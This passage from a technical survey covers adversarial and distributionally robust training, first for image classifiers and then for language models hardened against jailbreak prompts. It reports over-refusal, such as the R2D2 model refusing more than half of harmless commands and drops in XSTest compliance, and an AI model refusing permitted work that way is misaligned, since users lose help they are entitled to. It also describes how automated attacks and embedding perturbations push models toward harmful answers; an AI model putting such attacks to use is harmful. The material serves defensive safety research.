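*Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) uses a map of this kind to adapt a pretrained generator so that its images cause misclassification. (The published objective is minimised and includes the risk with a plus sign, which has to be a minus sign to raise the risk as intended.) *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) trains the map and the model together, alternating single updates, and proves convergence under regularity conditions that don't always require convexity.

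*Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) generates perturbed examples without a learned map. It starts from a training example and moves it towards higher loss using a process that also favours spread, so the samples cover a region instead of collapsing onto one peak. DALE adds noise to its steps for the same reason, but it confines each perturbation to a fixed set.

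These methods reduce the computation needed for sampling, but the worst-case images can still look unlike anything a scanner would produce. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) therefore builds the neighbourhood from generative models, so that the adversary can choose only among distributions that such models produce. In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) let the developer use any generator as the centre of the neighbourhood, even one that produces samples without giving probabilities. The adversary chooses from a second family of generators. The paper measures the distance between the two generators with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples alone, and trains with primal-dual updates.

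Restricting the adversary in this way addresses the objection that the method is too cautious, but it reintroduces the simulator's weakness, because the new scanner's images may lie outside what the generators can produce.

A learned adversary can also miss the worst distribution it is allowed to choose. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for losses convex in the model's parameters, the adversary's average shortfall during training adds directly to the bound on how far the final model is from optimal. When a developer checks a limit on the worst-case loss, the shortfall makes the measured loss too low. The dual certificate can only err by being too high, provided the search is concave, so the true worst-case loss lies between the two. A developer who can compute both knows that the model meets the limit $c$ if $c$ is above the certificate, and violates it if $c$ is below the loss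 on generated samples from the neighbourhood.

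## Whether adversarial training helps under natural shift

An upper bound on the loss under attack also applies to any natural shift that keeps each image within the perturbation set. Most natural shifts move images well outside it. For example, photographing the same chair from another angle changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. The bound doesn't cover these shifts, but adversarial training might still help if it teaches a network features that survive other changes too. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), recommends it on the grounds that training on worst-case perturbations produces smoother decision boundaries and so improves generalisation to shifted data. Measurements on image classifiers support this claim only in some cases.

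### ImageNet models on new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 designed to be more robust, for example through adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. The natural shifts used only unmodified images. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new test set collected by the same procedure as the original, and ObjectNet shows household objects in a variety of scenes.

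Comparing accuracy on the shifted images alone would mostly reward networks that are better at everything. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on the standard test set predicts accuracy on the shifted one almost perfectly, along a straight line once both are converted to log-odds. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*, the distance above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

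Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the standard accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is the accuracy on shifted images, and $\beta$ is the value the line predicts. A network can score well on this measure and still be less accurate on both test sets than the same network trained without the intervention. So they also reported *relative robustness*, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ due to the intervention.

Robustness to PGD attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($-0.05$). For robustness to image corruptions such as blur and noise, the correlation was 0.24. Training on more data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best such network narrowed the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

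Adversarially trained networks did stand out on two other kinds of shift. One was video, where the test counts a network's worst result among about 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to a person. The other was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet video frames, average | 6.7 points | −8.5 points |
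| YouTube video frames, average | 4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R, one network with PGD training and feature denoising | 22.7 points | 5.7 points |

(The relative figures for video are for ResNet-50 networks.) On video, adversarial training reduced the drop in accuracy, but the adversarially trained networks started from a much lower accuracy, so ordinary networks still classified more of the worst frames correctly. A robustness constraint limits the loss itself, not the drop, so the negative column is the relevant one. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training helped by both measures, but this result comes from a single network with a modified architecture.

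*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) offers a reason why accuracy under natural shift has a linear relation to standard accuracy, while accuracy under attack doesn't. In a simple Gaussian model, the linear relation holds across a wide range of classifiers when the direction of the shift is independent of them. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relation can become highly non-linear, and two classifiers with equal standard accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack.

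### Spurious features

A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. In the Waterbirds images, the background is a spurious feature, and a network that relies on it misclassifies a duck in a field. The bird's shape is a core feature, which predicts the label wherever the bird is.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training often encourages such shortcuts. If a network looks only at the bird when classifying a bird image, the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on the bird. The background may be a less reliable clue on ordinary images, but it becomes worth using once the attack has made the bird less reliable.

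They show this in linear regression, and a case with two features and no noise shows how it works. Let $x_1$ be the core feature and $x_2$ the background. Both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the label is $y=x_1$. The model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and the loss is the squared error.

An attacker who may change the features by a total Euclidean length of $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, and always in the harmful direction. The loss under attack is therefore $\mathbb{E}\big[(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2\big]$. For Gaussian data this equals

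$$\sigma^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\|\theta\|+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary loss. The attacked loss falls if the weights get shorter without $\sigma$ rising much. Because the two features nearly agree, weights of $(0.5,0.5)$ predict almost as well as $(1,0)$, and their length is 0.71 instead of 1.

With $\varepsilon=1$ the results are:

| Model | Weights | Ordinary loss | Loss under attack | Loss if the correlation vanishes |
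|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ordinary data | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best under attack, core feature only | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Best under attack, both features | (0.46, 0.31) | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

Every model that ignores the background has an expected loss of at least 0.90 under attack. The model with the lowest loss under attack also has the highest loss of any model when the background stops matching.

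The benefit of spreading weight onto the background depends on the norm that limits the attack. If the attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights in $\theta$ instead of its length. That sum is 1 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, so spreading the weight gains nothing, since the attacker can change the background without changing the core feature any less. Spreading helps again if the background varies on a larger scale. A background feature with three times the spread needs only a third of the weight to contribute as much, so the same $\varepsilon$ does less damage through it. Moayeri and colleagues found both patterns with two core and three spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations, the models that used all five features were consistently more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones.

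### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks on images with altered backgrounds. The adversarially trained networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each architecture trained under two norms with five budgets per norm.

ImageNet-9 includes images of objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. The background gap is the accuracy with a background from the same class minus the accuracy with a random one. Nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest Euclidean budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, against 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, after only the last layer was retrained, all ten had a larger gap than the ordinary networks between accuracy on birds with matching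 backgrounds and accuracy on birds with mismatched ones.

Of the ten networks trained against per-pixel attacks, five had a larger gap on ImageNet-9 and six on Waterbirds. These counts are about what one would expect if this training had no effect on background use. The trade-off is therefore well supported for Euclidean attacks but weakly supported for the per-pixel attacks that most CIFAR-10 comparisons use.

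The ObjectNet result is also weaker than it looks. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its standard accuracy. This ratio stayed roughly constant on ImageNet-C, whose blur and noise leave the background as informative as before, but fell for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which breaks the link between object and background. They conclude that adversarial training hurts only when a shift breaks spurious correlations. But the ratio can fall just because adversarially trained networks have lower standard accuracy. Suppose a shift lowers every network's log-odds of being right by 1.5. A network with 76% standard accuracy then keeps 54% of that accuracy, and one with 56% keeps only 39%, although both lie on the same line and neither has any effective robustness. The experiments with pasted backgrounds are better evidence because they change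 only the background.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse effect, that of a spurious correlation on robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures in five classes were slightly red and most in the other five slightly green. When the test images kept this link between tint and class, networks trained on data with a stronger link were more accurate on clean images, and their accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much. Using the tint helps a network satisfy an adversarial constraint on such data.

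### When perturbations help and when they hurt

Moayeri and colleagues analysed the loss, which doesn't determine the model's accuracy on each group. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) worked out those accuracies in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* and found conditions under which the trade-off reverses.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so they replaced it with two stages.

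1. Fit a linear classifier to clean training data in which the background matches the label in, say, 95% of examples.
2. Move every training example by one step in the direction that hurts this classifier most.
3. Fit a second classifier to the moved examples.
4. Compare both classifiers on clean test data in which the background matches the label only half the time.

For the second classifier, the moved examples are a distribution shift, as defined in the first section.

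The labels are $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The core feature is normally distributed around $y\mu_1$. The background feature is distributed around $y\mu_2$ in a share $\zeta$ of the examples (the majority) and around $-y\mu_2$ in the rest (the minority). A larger $\mu$ makes a feature easier to separate by class. For single features with variance 1 and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per feature, the main theorem gives the second classifier these weights, up to a common scale:

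$$w_1=\mu_1-\varepsilon,\qquad w_2=c\,\mu_2-\varepsilon$$

The coefficient $c$ solves

$$c=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\phi\Big),\qquad \phi=\frac{\mu_2w_2\,(w_1^2-\varepsilon w_2)}{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

The logarithm measures how strong the correlation is. The correction $\phi$ reflects which examples lie near the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights can still alter a prediction. If nearly all of these belong to the majority, $c$ is close to 1 and the classifier leans on the background. If the minority is well represented among them, $c$ is smaller. (The published theorem prints the clean classifier's coefficient in two places where its proof gives $c$, and the published formula for group accuracy lacks a factor of one half, so it can exceed 100%.)

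Solving the model for three cases, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a Euclidean budget scaled to match, gives the following accuracies on the balanced test data.

| Majority share | $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ | Clean training | Per-feature perturbation | Euclidean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 63.0% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 96.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 82.4% | 82.8% | 54.2% |

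In the first row, the per-feature perturbation halves the core signal, from 1 to 0.5, but lowers the majority's background signal only from 2 to 1.5. In the minority, the background signal for the wrong label grows from 2 to 2.5. For the best classifier, $c$ rises from 0.45 to 0.97 and accuracy on the minority falls from 28% to 6%. In the second row, the core feature is stronger than the background, so the same perturbation reduces the background signal by a larger fraction and the classifier relies less on the background.

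The Euclidean perturbation does the most harm in the third row. The correlation there is only 70%, so the clean classifier relies mainly on the core feature. The attack therefore perturbs that feature almost entirely, which makes the second classifier rely on the background instead. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack would shift to the background once the classifier began to rely on it, so this figure probably exaggerates the harm.

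These cases agree with the regimes that Wang and colleagues report. When the background is easier to separate than the core feature and the correlation is severe, both kinds of perturbation hurt. Per-feature perturbations can help over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation is moderate, and even when it is 95% if the core feature is easier to separate. Euclidean perturbations generally hurt, and Wang and colleagues attribute the few gains in the experiments to noise.

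The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Their theoretical plots use a budget of 0.01, at which the per-feature perturbation makes the result about half a percentage point worse in the first row of the table and about a hundredth of a point better in the second.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory with linear classifiers on simulated data with two features. They also ran standard adversarial training for 100 epochs, attacking the current classifier at each step, and found the same pattern. They tested no real images because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the core features of a photograph are. For the same reason, a developer can't yet tell which row of the table applies to a hospital's scans.

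### Gains outside photographs, and on nearby changes

Other results are positive. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that improvement and cites earlier studies that found gains under several kinds of shift, including shifts in correlations. The finding fits the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which adversarial training can help or hurt depending on the data, but doesn't test it.

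Robustness seems to carry over best to changes that resemble those used in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a semi-transparent geometric mask over half of the images. The networks became more robust to masks with other shapes but not to masks in new colours. The masks were fixed patterns, so this too was training on a distribution shift.

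### Attacks on shifted images

The shifted images so far were free of attacks, but a deployed system may face shift and attack at once, as when someone attacks a classifier that is processing images from a new camera. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of this combination, with about 60,700 evaluations of 706 adversarially trained networks. It covers 23 natural shifts and six kinds of attack that the networks had not seen in training.

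Under shift, robustness fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 networks trained against per-pixel attacks, 31% for those trained against Euclidean attacks, and 24% for ImageNet networks trained against per-pixel attacks. The relationship between accuracy under attack on the ordinary test set and accuracy under attack on shifted images was almost perfectly linear. *RobustBench* had reported a similar relationship, but only for three shifts and 39 networks of similar design. The benchmark's project page argues that the wider range of architectures and training methods makes the new result more reliable.

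Improving robustness on ordinary data therefore improves it on shifted data. But *OODRobustBench* extrapolates the linear trend and concludes that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift.

This doesn't contradict the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues found. They tested whether models that resist attacks are more accurate on *unattacked* shifted images than their standard accuracy would predict, while this benchmark measures whether resistance to attacks persists under shift. Later work separates the two. For example, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the benchmark to report both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on shifted data.

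### Which constraints to write down

A developer can rely on an adversarial constraint in place of a natural-shift constraint only if the shift stays within the perturbation set, as faint sensor noise may. Even the changes between neighbouring video frames fall outside that set, and on those frames ordinary networks had lower error rates on average than adversarially trained ones. Using a natural-shift constraint in place of an adversarial one works even less well, as the earlier results for networks trained on random noise showed.

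For changes of background, viewpoint or hospital, a developer who wants both kinds of robustness should state one requirement for attacked images from $D_0$ and another for unattacked images from the shifted distribution $D_1$. The sample from $D_1$ should include cases where the suspected shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. These cases matter most because spurious correlations are harder for networks than other shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that the difference was significant, even when several other shifts were combined. If such images are too rare, the developer can paste objects onto random backgrounds, as ImageNet-9 does, though the simulated shift may differ from the real one.

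The two requirements can conflict. In the regression example, suppose the loss may not exceed 0.7 under attack or 0.1 once the correlation vanishes. No model meets both limits, because any model that meets the second has a loss of at least about 0.75 under attack. Both dual variables would keep rising, and the developer would have to relax a limit or reconsider whether the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1.

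Capping the attacked loss instead of minimising it reduces the conflict. Minimising the ordinary loss with the attacked loss capped at 0.7 gives weights of about 0.65 and 0.27. The loss after the correlation vanishes is then 0.20, roughly half that of the model that does best under attack.

If attacks are likely to continue after the shift, the developer needs a limit on expected loss for attacked images from $D_1$. That limit also covers unattacked images from $D_1$, since the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The limit has to be achievable, and the straight line in *OODRobustBench* gives a first estimate of what current training methods can reach.

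## Language models: constraints over adversarial prompts

Chatbots face distribution shift and attacks at the same time. Their users word requests in ways the training data did not cover, and some do so deliberately to get help the chatbot should refuse. The earlier experiment on language-model agents only trained a classifier to predict whether the agents would succeed. Here the model writes the response itself, which changes what the constraint averages over.

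### Prompts and sampled responses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)$ to every possible response $y$ and draws one token at a time, so the same prompt can get different answers. A cost $C(x,y)$ scores each response, for instance with 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The constrained problem is then

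$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le c$$

The objective averages over $D_0$, which pairs ordinary requests with good responses. The constraint averages over adversarial prompts from $A$ and over the model's possible responses to each prompt. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the probability that a random adversarial prompt gets a harmful response.

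Even if $A$ is a fixed file of prompts, the responses come from the current model, so the developer has to generate new responses as training proceeds. Training also can't differentiate the cost through the random sampling of responses. It has to adjust the probability of each sampled response according to its cost, which makes the updates noisy. Limiting the probability of one harmful response written in advance needs less computation, but the model may still give a different harmful response.

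As with images, average loss can hide failures concentrated on particular prompts. If a model always responds harmfully to the same 5% of prompts, anyone who finds one of them can get a harmful response every time they use it.

A model that refuses every request has an expected cost of zero. The objective discourages this, but only for the kinds of request that $D_0$ contains. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, therefore add a limit on refusals of safe requests. They start from a reference model that is helpful but unsafe, keep the new model close to it on safe requests, and impose two pointwise constraints:

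$$\pi_\theta(y_r\,|\,x)\ge\varepsilon_U\ \text{ for almost every unsafe }x,\qquad \pi_\theta(y_r\,|\,x)\le\varepsilon_H\ \text{ for almost every safe }x$$

Here $y_r$ is a refusal. If $y_r$ is one particular text, its length affects the levels. If the model gives each token a probability of 90%, a 20-token refusal has a probability of 12%. A model can also meet the limit on safe requests by refusing them with different wording. The distribution of unsafe prompts is fixed during training, so this is a constraint on a distribution shift until someone searches for new prompts against the current model.

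### Why adversarial prompts are hard to sample

An attack on an image can change each pixel slightly, following the gradient of the loss. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because each position in a prompt holds one token from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible texts of 20 tokens.

Language models also have no natural perturbation set. An image classifier should give the same label when an image changes slightly, so the allowed changes are small. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) explains that safety training instead aims to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. The adversary therefore doesn't have to preserve the prompt's meaning.

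Searching over text takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted the computation in R2D2, an adversarial training method that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had published that year. Each attack update took 2,570 forward and backward passes through the network, and the whole training run took about 166 million.

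Attackers also adapt to defences. Xhonneux and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that succeeded nearly 100% of the time on widely used models in 2024. A developer who trains on a fixed sample from $A$ therefore can't assume that future attacks will come from the same distribution.

### Perturbing embeddings

The network converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues let the adversary move each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$, which they set relative to the average size of an embedding. Training repeats these steps:

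1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and the refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Take ten gradient steps on the perturbation $\delta$ to make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Update the network to lower the sum
$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)+\log\pi_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)$$
The first term makes the refusal more likely under the perturbation, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely.
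4. Add the ordinary loss on useful conversations, with seven of these for every harmful request.

An attack takes 20 passes instead of 2,570. The full training run took 234,000 passes, a reduction that comes partly from attacking about a tenth as many examples.

CAT is a penalty method that gives the refusal and harmful-answer terms a fixed weight of 0.5 each and the loss on useful conversations a weight of 1. The harmful-answer term has no lower limit, because the probability of a harmful answer can always get closer to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term could dominate training until the model stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cut-off for each term, below which reducing it further has little effect on the total loss. The result resembles a fixed-weight penalty on the amount by which each term exceeds a constraint level.

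Their second method, CAPO, needs no useful conversations. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, and penalises the squared distance between this number and a target. With their usual setting the target is 2, so the refusal should gain a factor of about 7.4 over the harmful answer. (Anyone reproducing the methods should check the published formulas. The cut-off flattens the loss above the threshold instead of below it, and a minus sign in CAPO would push the model away from its target.)

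The evaluation used 40 harmful requests, three automated attacks that search for written prompts, and 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style, such as "Tell me a story".

| Model and training | Highest success rate of the three attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 40% | 97.5% |
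| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 60% | 42.5% |

Perturbing embeddings clearly helped against some written prompts, but on Phi-3-mini and Mistral one attack remained about as successful as before. The 0% result for CAPO comes from only 40 requests, so the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as 7%.

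The R2D2 model refused more than half of the 40 harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful training requests are nearly all commands, so the model had learned to refuse commands. The style of a request is a spurious feature, like the water in photos of waterbirds. Standard tests of knowledge didn't reveal this problem because they don't present questions in the chat format. When the researchers put 5,700 exam questions in that format, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, a much smaller gap than on the earlier harmless requests.

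### Perturbing activations

A network also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, at every layer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed these at four layers. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might reach the causes of harmful behaviour more directly. The adversary uses PGD to make a harmful answer more likely, but it can change activations only at the prompt's positions because the defender trains on a different response.

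The most successful of six attacks worked 48.8% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B, 14.3% after refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations. The model trained with perturbations still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

An automated judge classified each attack as successful or not. From reading examples, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported might be false alarms. Such errors matter when the constraint is strict. If 1% of responses are harmful and the judge also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is about 2%. Training the model to keep the measured rate within 1% would push it to avoid responses the judge flags, including harmless ones.

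### From perturbed embeddings to written prompts

*MixAT* (2025) notes that a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no token, so nobody could type the prompts that CAT trains on. Most rewordings also lie outside CAT's perturbation set. Two embeddings of equal length differ by at most 5% of that length only if the angle between them is less than 3 degrees, which is unlikely for the embeddings of different words. Limiting the worst-case loss over perturbed embeddings therefore does not bound the loss over written prompts, and only experiments can show whether CAT protects against them.

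Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under one attack that searches over text. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all trained from Gemma with CAPO. The correlation suggests that embedding attacks can predict the results of that text attack for similar models, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of prompt.

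Theory partly explains continuous adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies simplified networks that learn linear regression from examples in their prompt, and perturbs the embeddings of those examples. The paper uses this analysis to develop a modified method, ER-CAT, and tests it on six language models and six attacks. The simplified setting makes a proof possible, but nothing in linear regression corresponds to rewording a request.

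Hu and colleagues measured the gap on written prompts. They distinguish prompts that exploit one model's weaknesses from natural prompts that tend to produce harmful responses in many models. In the terms of the first section, the model-specific prompts are adversarial perturbations and the natural prompts are a distribution shift. Using better attacks during training helps with the perturbations, but handling the shift requires training prompts that cover more of the language people use.

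They sampled varied prompts from a text generator, kept 16 for each harmful request, and applied CAT to these 1,600 prompts. They call the combination distributional adversarial training (DAT). CAT recomputes the embedding perturbations as the model changes during training, but the generated prompts stay fixed. They tested DAT on 100 harmful requests, with attacks that included newly generated prompts, and on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers safe requests that look unsafe.

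| Training of Llama 3 8B | Generated prompts succeed | Highest success rate of four other attacks | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 99% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | 88% | 13% | 46.4% |
| Perturbed activations | 94% | 15% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 77% | 4% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 32% | 8% | 46.4% |

CAT and perturbed activations protected well against the four other attacks but hardly at all against generated prompts. Training on generated prompts alone helped against those prompts but was weak against the other attacks. *MixAT* adds text attacks to the embedding perturbations, but at least one attack still succeeded on 77% of requests. DAT did reasonably well against both generated prompts and the other attacks, and reduced that figure to 36%.

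The comparison favours DAT because its training and test prompts came from the same sampling method, so its advantage might be smaller on natural prompts from another source. Measured over-refusal also depends heavily on the requests used. The model trained with perturbed activations answered 44.4% of the XSTest requests, although the same kind of training had left compliance with harmless requests at 99.8% in the earlier study.

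DAT made Qwen 2.5 14B more robust but reduced the share of XSTest requests it answered from 74.8% to 46.4%. Hu and colleagues report that, when compliance is kept near its original level, DAT is still as robust to generated prompts as earlier methods. That is a low standard, since the earlier methods in the table resisted these prompts on at most 23% of requests.

Training on more generated prompts per harmful request reduced the success rate of attacks with generated prompts from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16. The choice of prompts also mattered. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 most effective candidates resisted 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective.

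A theorem in the same paper bounds the error from using generated prompts by $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss and $\varepsilon$ is now the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts. The bound is of the same kind as the one for simulated scanner images, and the distance is just as hard to measure. The average also weights prompts by how often they occur with harmful text, whereas an attacker can use the same rare prompt every time.

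Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps for the embedding perturbations but not the size of the perturbations. The exact worst-case loss over perturbations of any size would be useless as a constraint, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that an unlimited embedding attack breaks every model they trained. Training instead controls the loss under one short search, so a stated level $c$ would mean little without the search settings.

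Reweighting the training prompts is another option. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) combines embedding perturbations with a worst case over nearby weightings of the examples. It measures how close the weightings are with an f-divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence. Reweighting can direct training towards the requests the model handles worst, but like the KL neighbourhoods discussed earlier, it doesn't add wording that the training set lacks.

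### Constrained alignment

Unlike these methods, constrained alignment sets a limit on harm and adjusts the weight on harm during training. It usually applies the limit to ordinary datasets of prompts rather than to attacks on the current model. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to earn a high reward.

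In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which trains a separate cost model on judgements of which response is more harmful. It then solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le 0$$

with a further limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training uses the primal-dual loop from the first section.

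This average can be low even when most attacks succeed. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks that succeed 90% of the time, and 0.1% of the other prompts get a harmful response. The overall rate is then just under 1%, so the model would meet a limit of 1%. A developer who cares about attacks needs a separate constraint on the rate of harmful responses to them.

The level is also harder to interpret than an error rate. Cost models are usually trained only on the difference between the costs of two responses, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Even then, a language model whose responses have a cost of $-1$ in 90% of cases and $+9$ in the rest has an average cost of zero, although 10% of its responses are scored as harmful.

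Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts held back from training. They train the model under a stricter constraint, then use the held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model. With 1,000 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of 2 and a limit of zero, the average cost on those prompts has to be about $-0.10$ or lower to pass at 95% confidence.

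They report that the method produced safe models with high probability when applied to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The guarantee applies to new prompts from the same distribution and to harm as the cost model measures it. It also assumes a single test. If a developer tests ten unsafe models and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if the tests are independent.

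Other methods make the dual problem easier to solve. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives a formula for the dual function, so a developer can find the dual variable before training the model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains two models instead of three and proves bounds on the constraint violation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillation between the model and the dual variable and gives guarantees for the last model that training produces, which is the one a developer deploys.

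### Setting the dual variable without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the network's weights unchanged and use the dual variable when the model answers. For a given $\lambda$, the best distribution of responses is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\,|\,x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

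where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and a larger $\beta$ keeps the responses closer to it. The optimisation is over all distributions of responses instead of network weights, so there is no duality gap if some distribution meets the limit with room to spare. The expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the right value.

For example, suppose a model is equally likely to give a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 1, or a refusal with reward 0 and cost 0. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the formula gives the harmful answer a probability of 88%. Limiting this probability to 10% requires $\lambda=2+\ln 9$, or about 4.2.

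In practice, the method estimates $\lambda$ from sampled responses to a small set of calibration prompts. The deployed system then draws several responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda C$. This differs from sampling from $\pi_\lambda$, although Chittepu and colleagues present it as the solution of the constrained problem. In the example, with four responses per prompt, the system returns the harmful answer 94% of the time for any $\lambda$ below 2 and 6% of the time for any $\lambda$ above 2. No value of $\lambda$ gives exactly 10%, and 4.2 is much larger than necessary.

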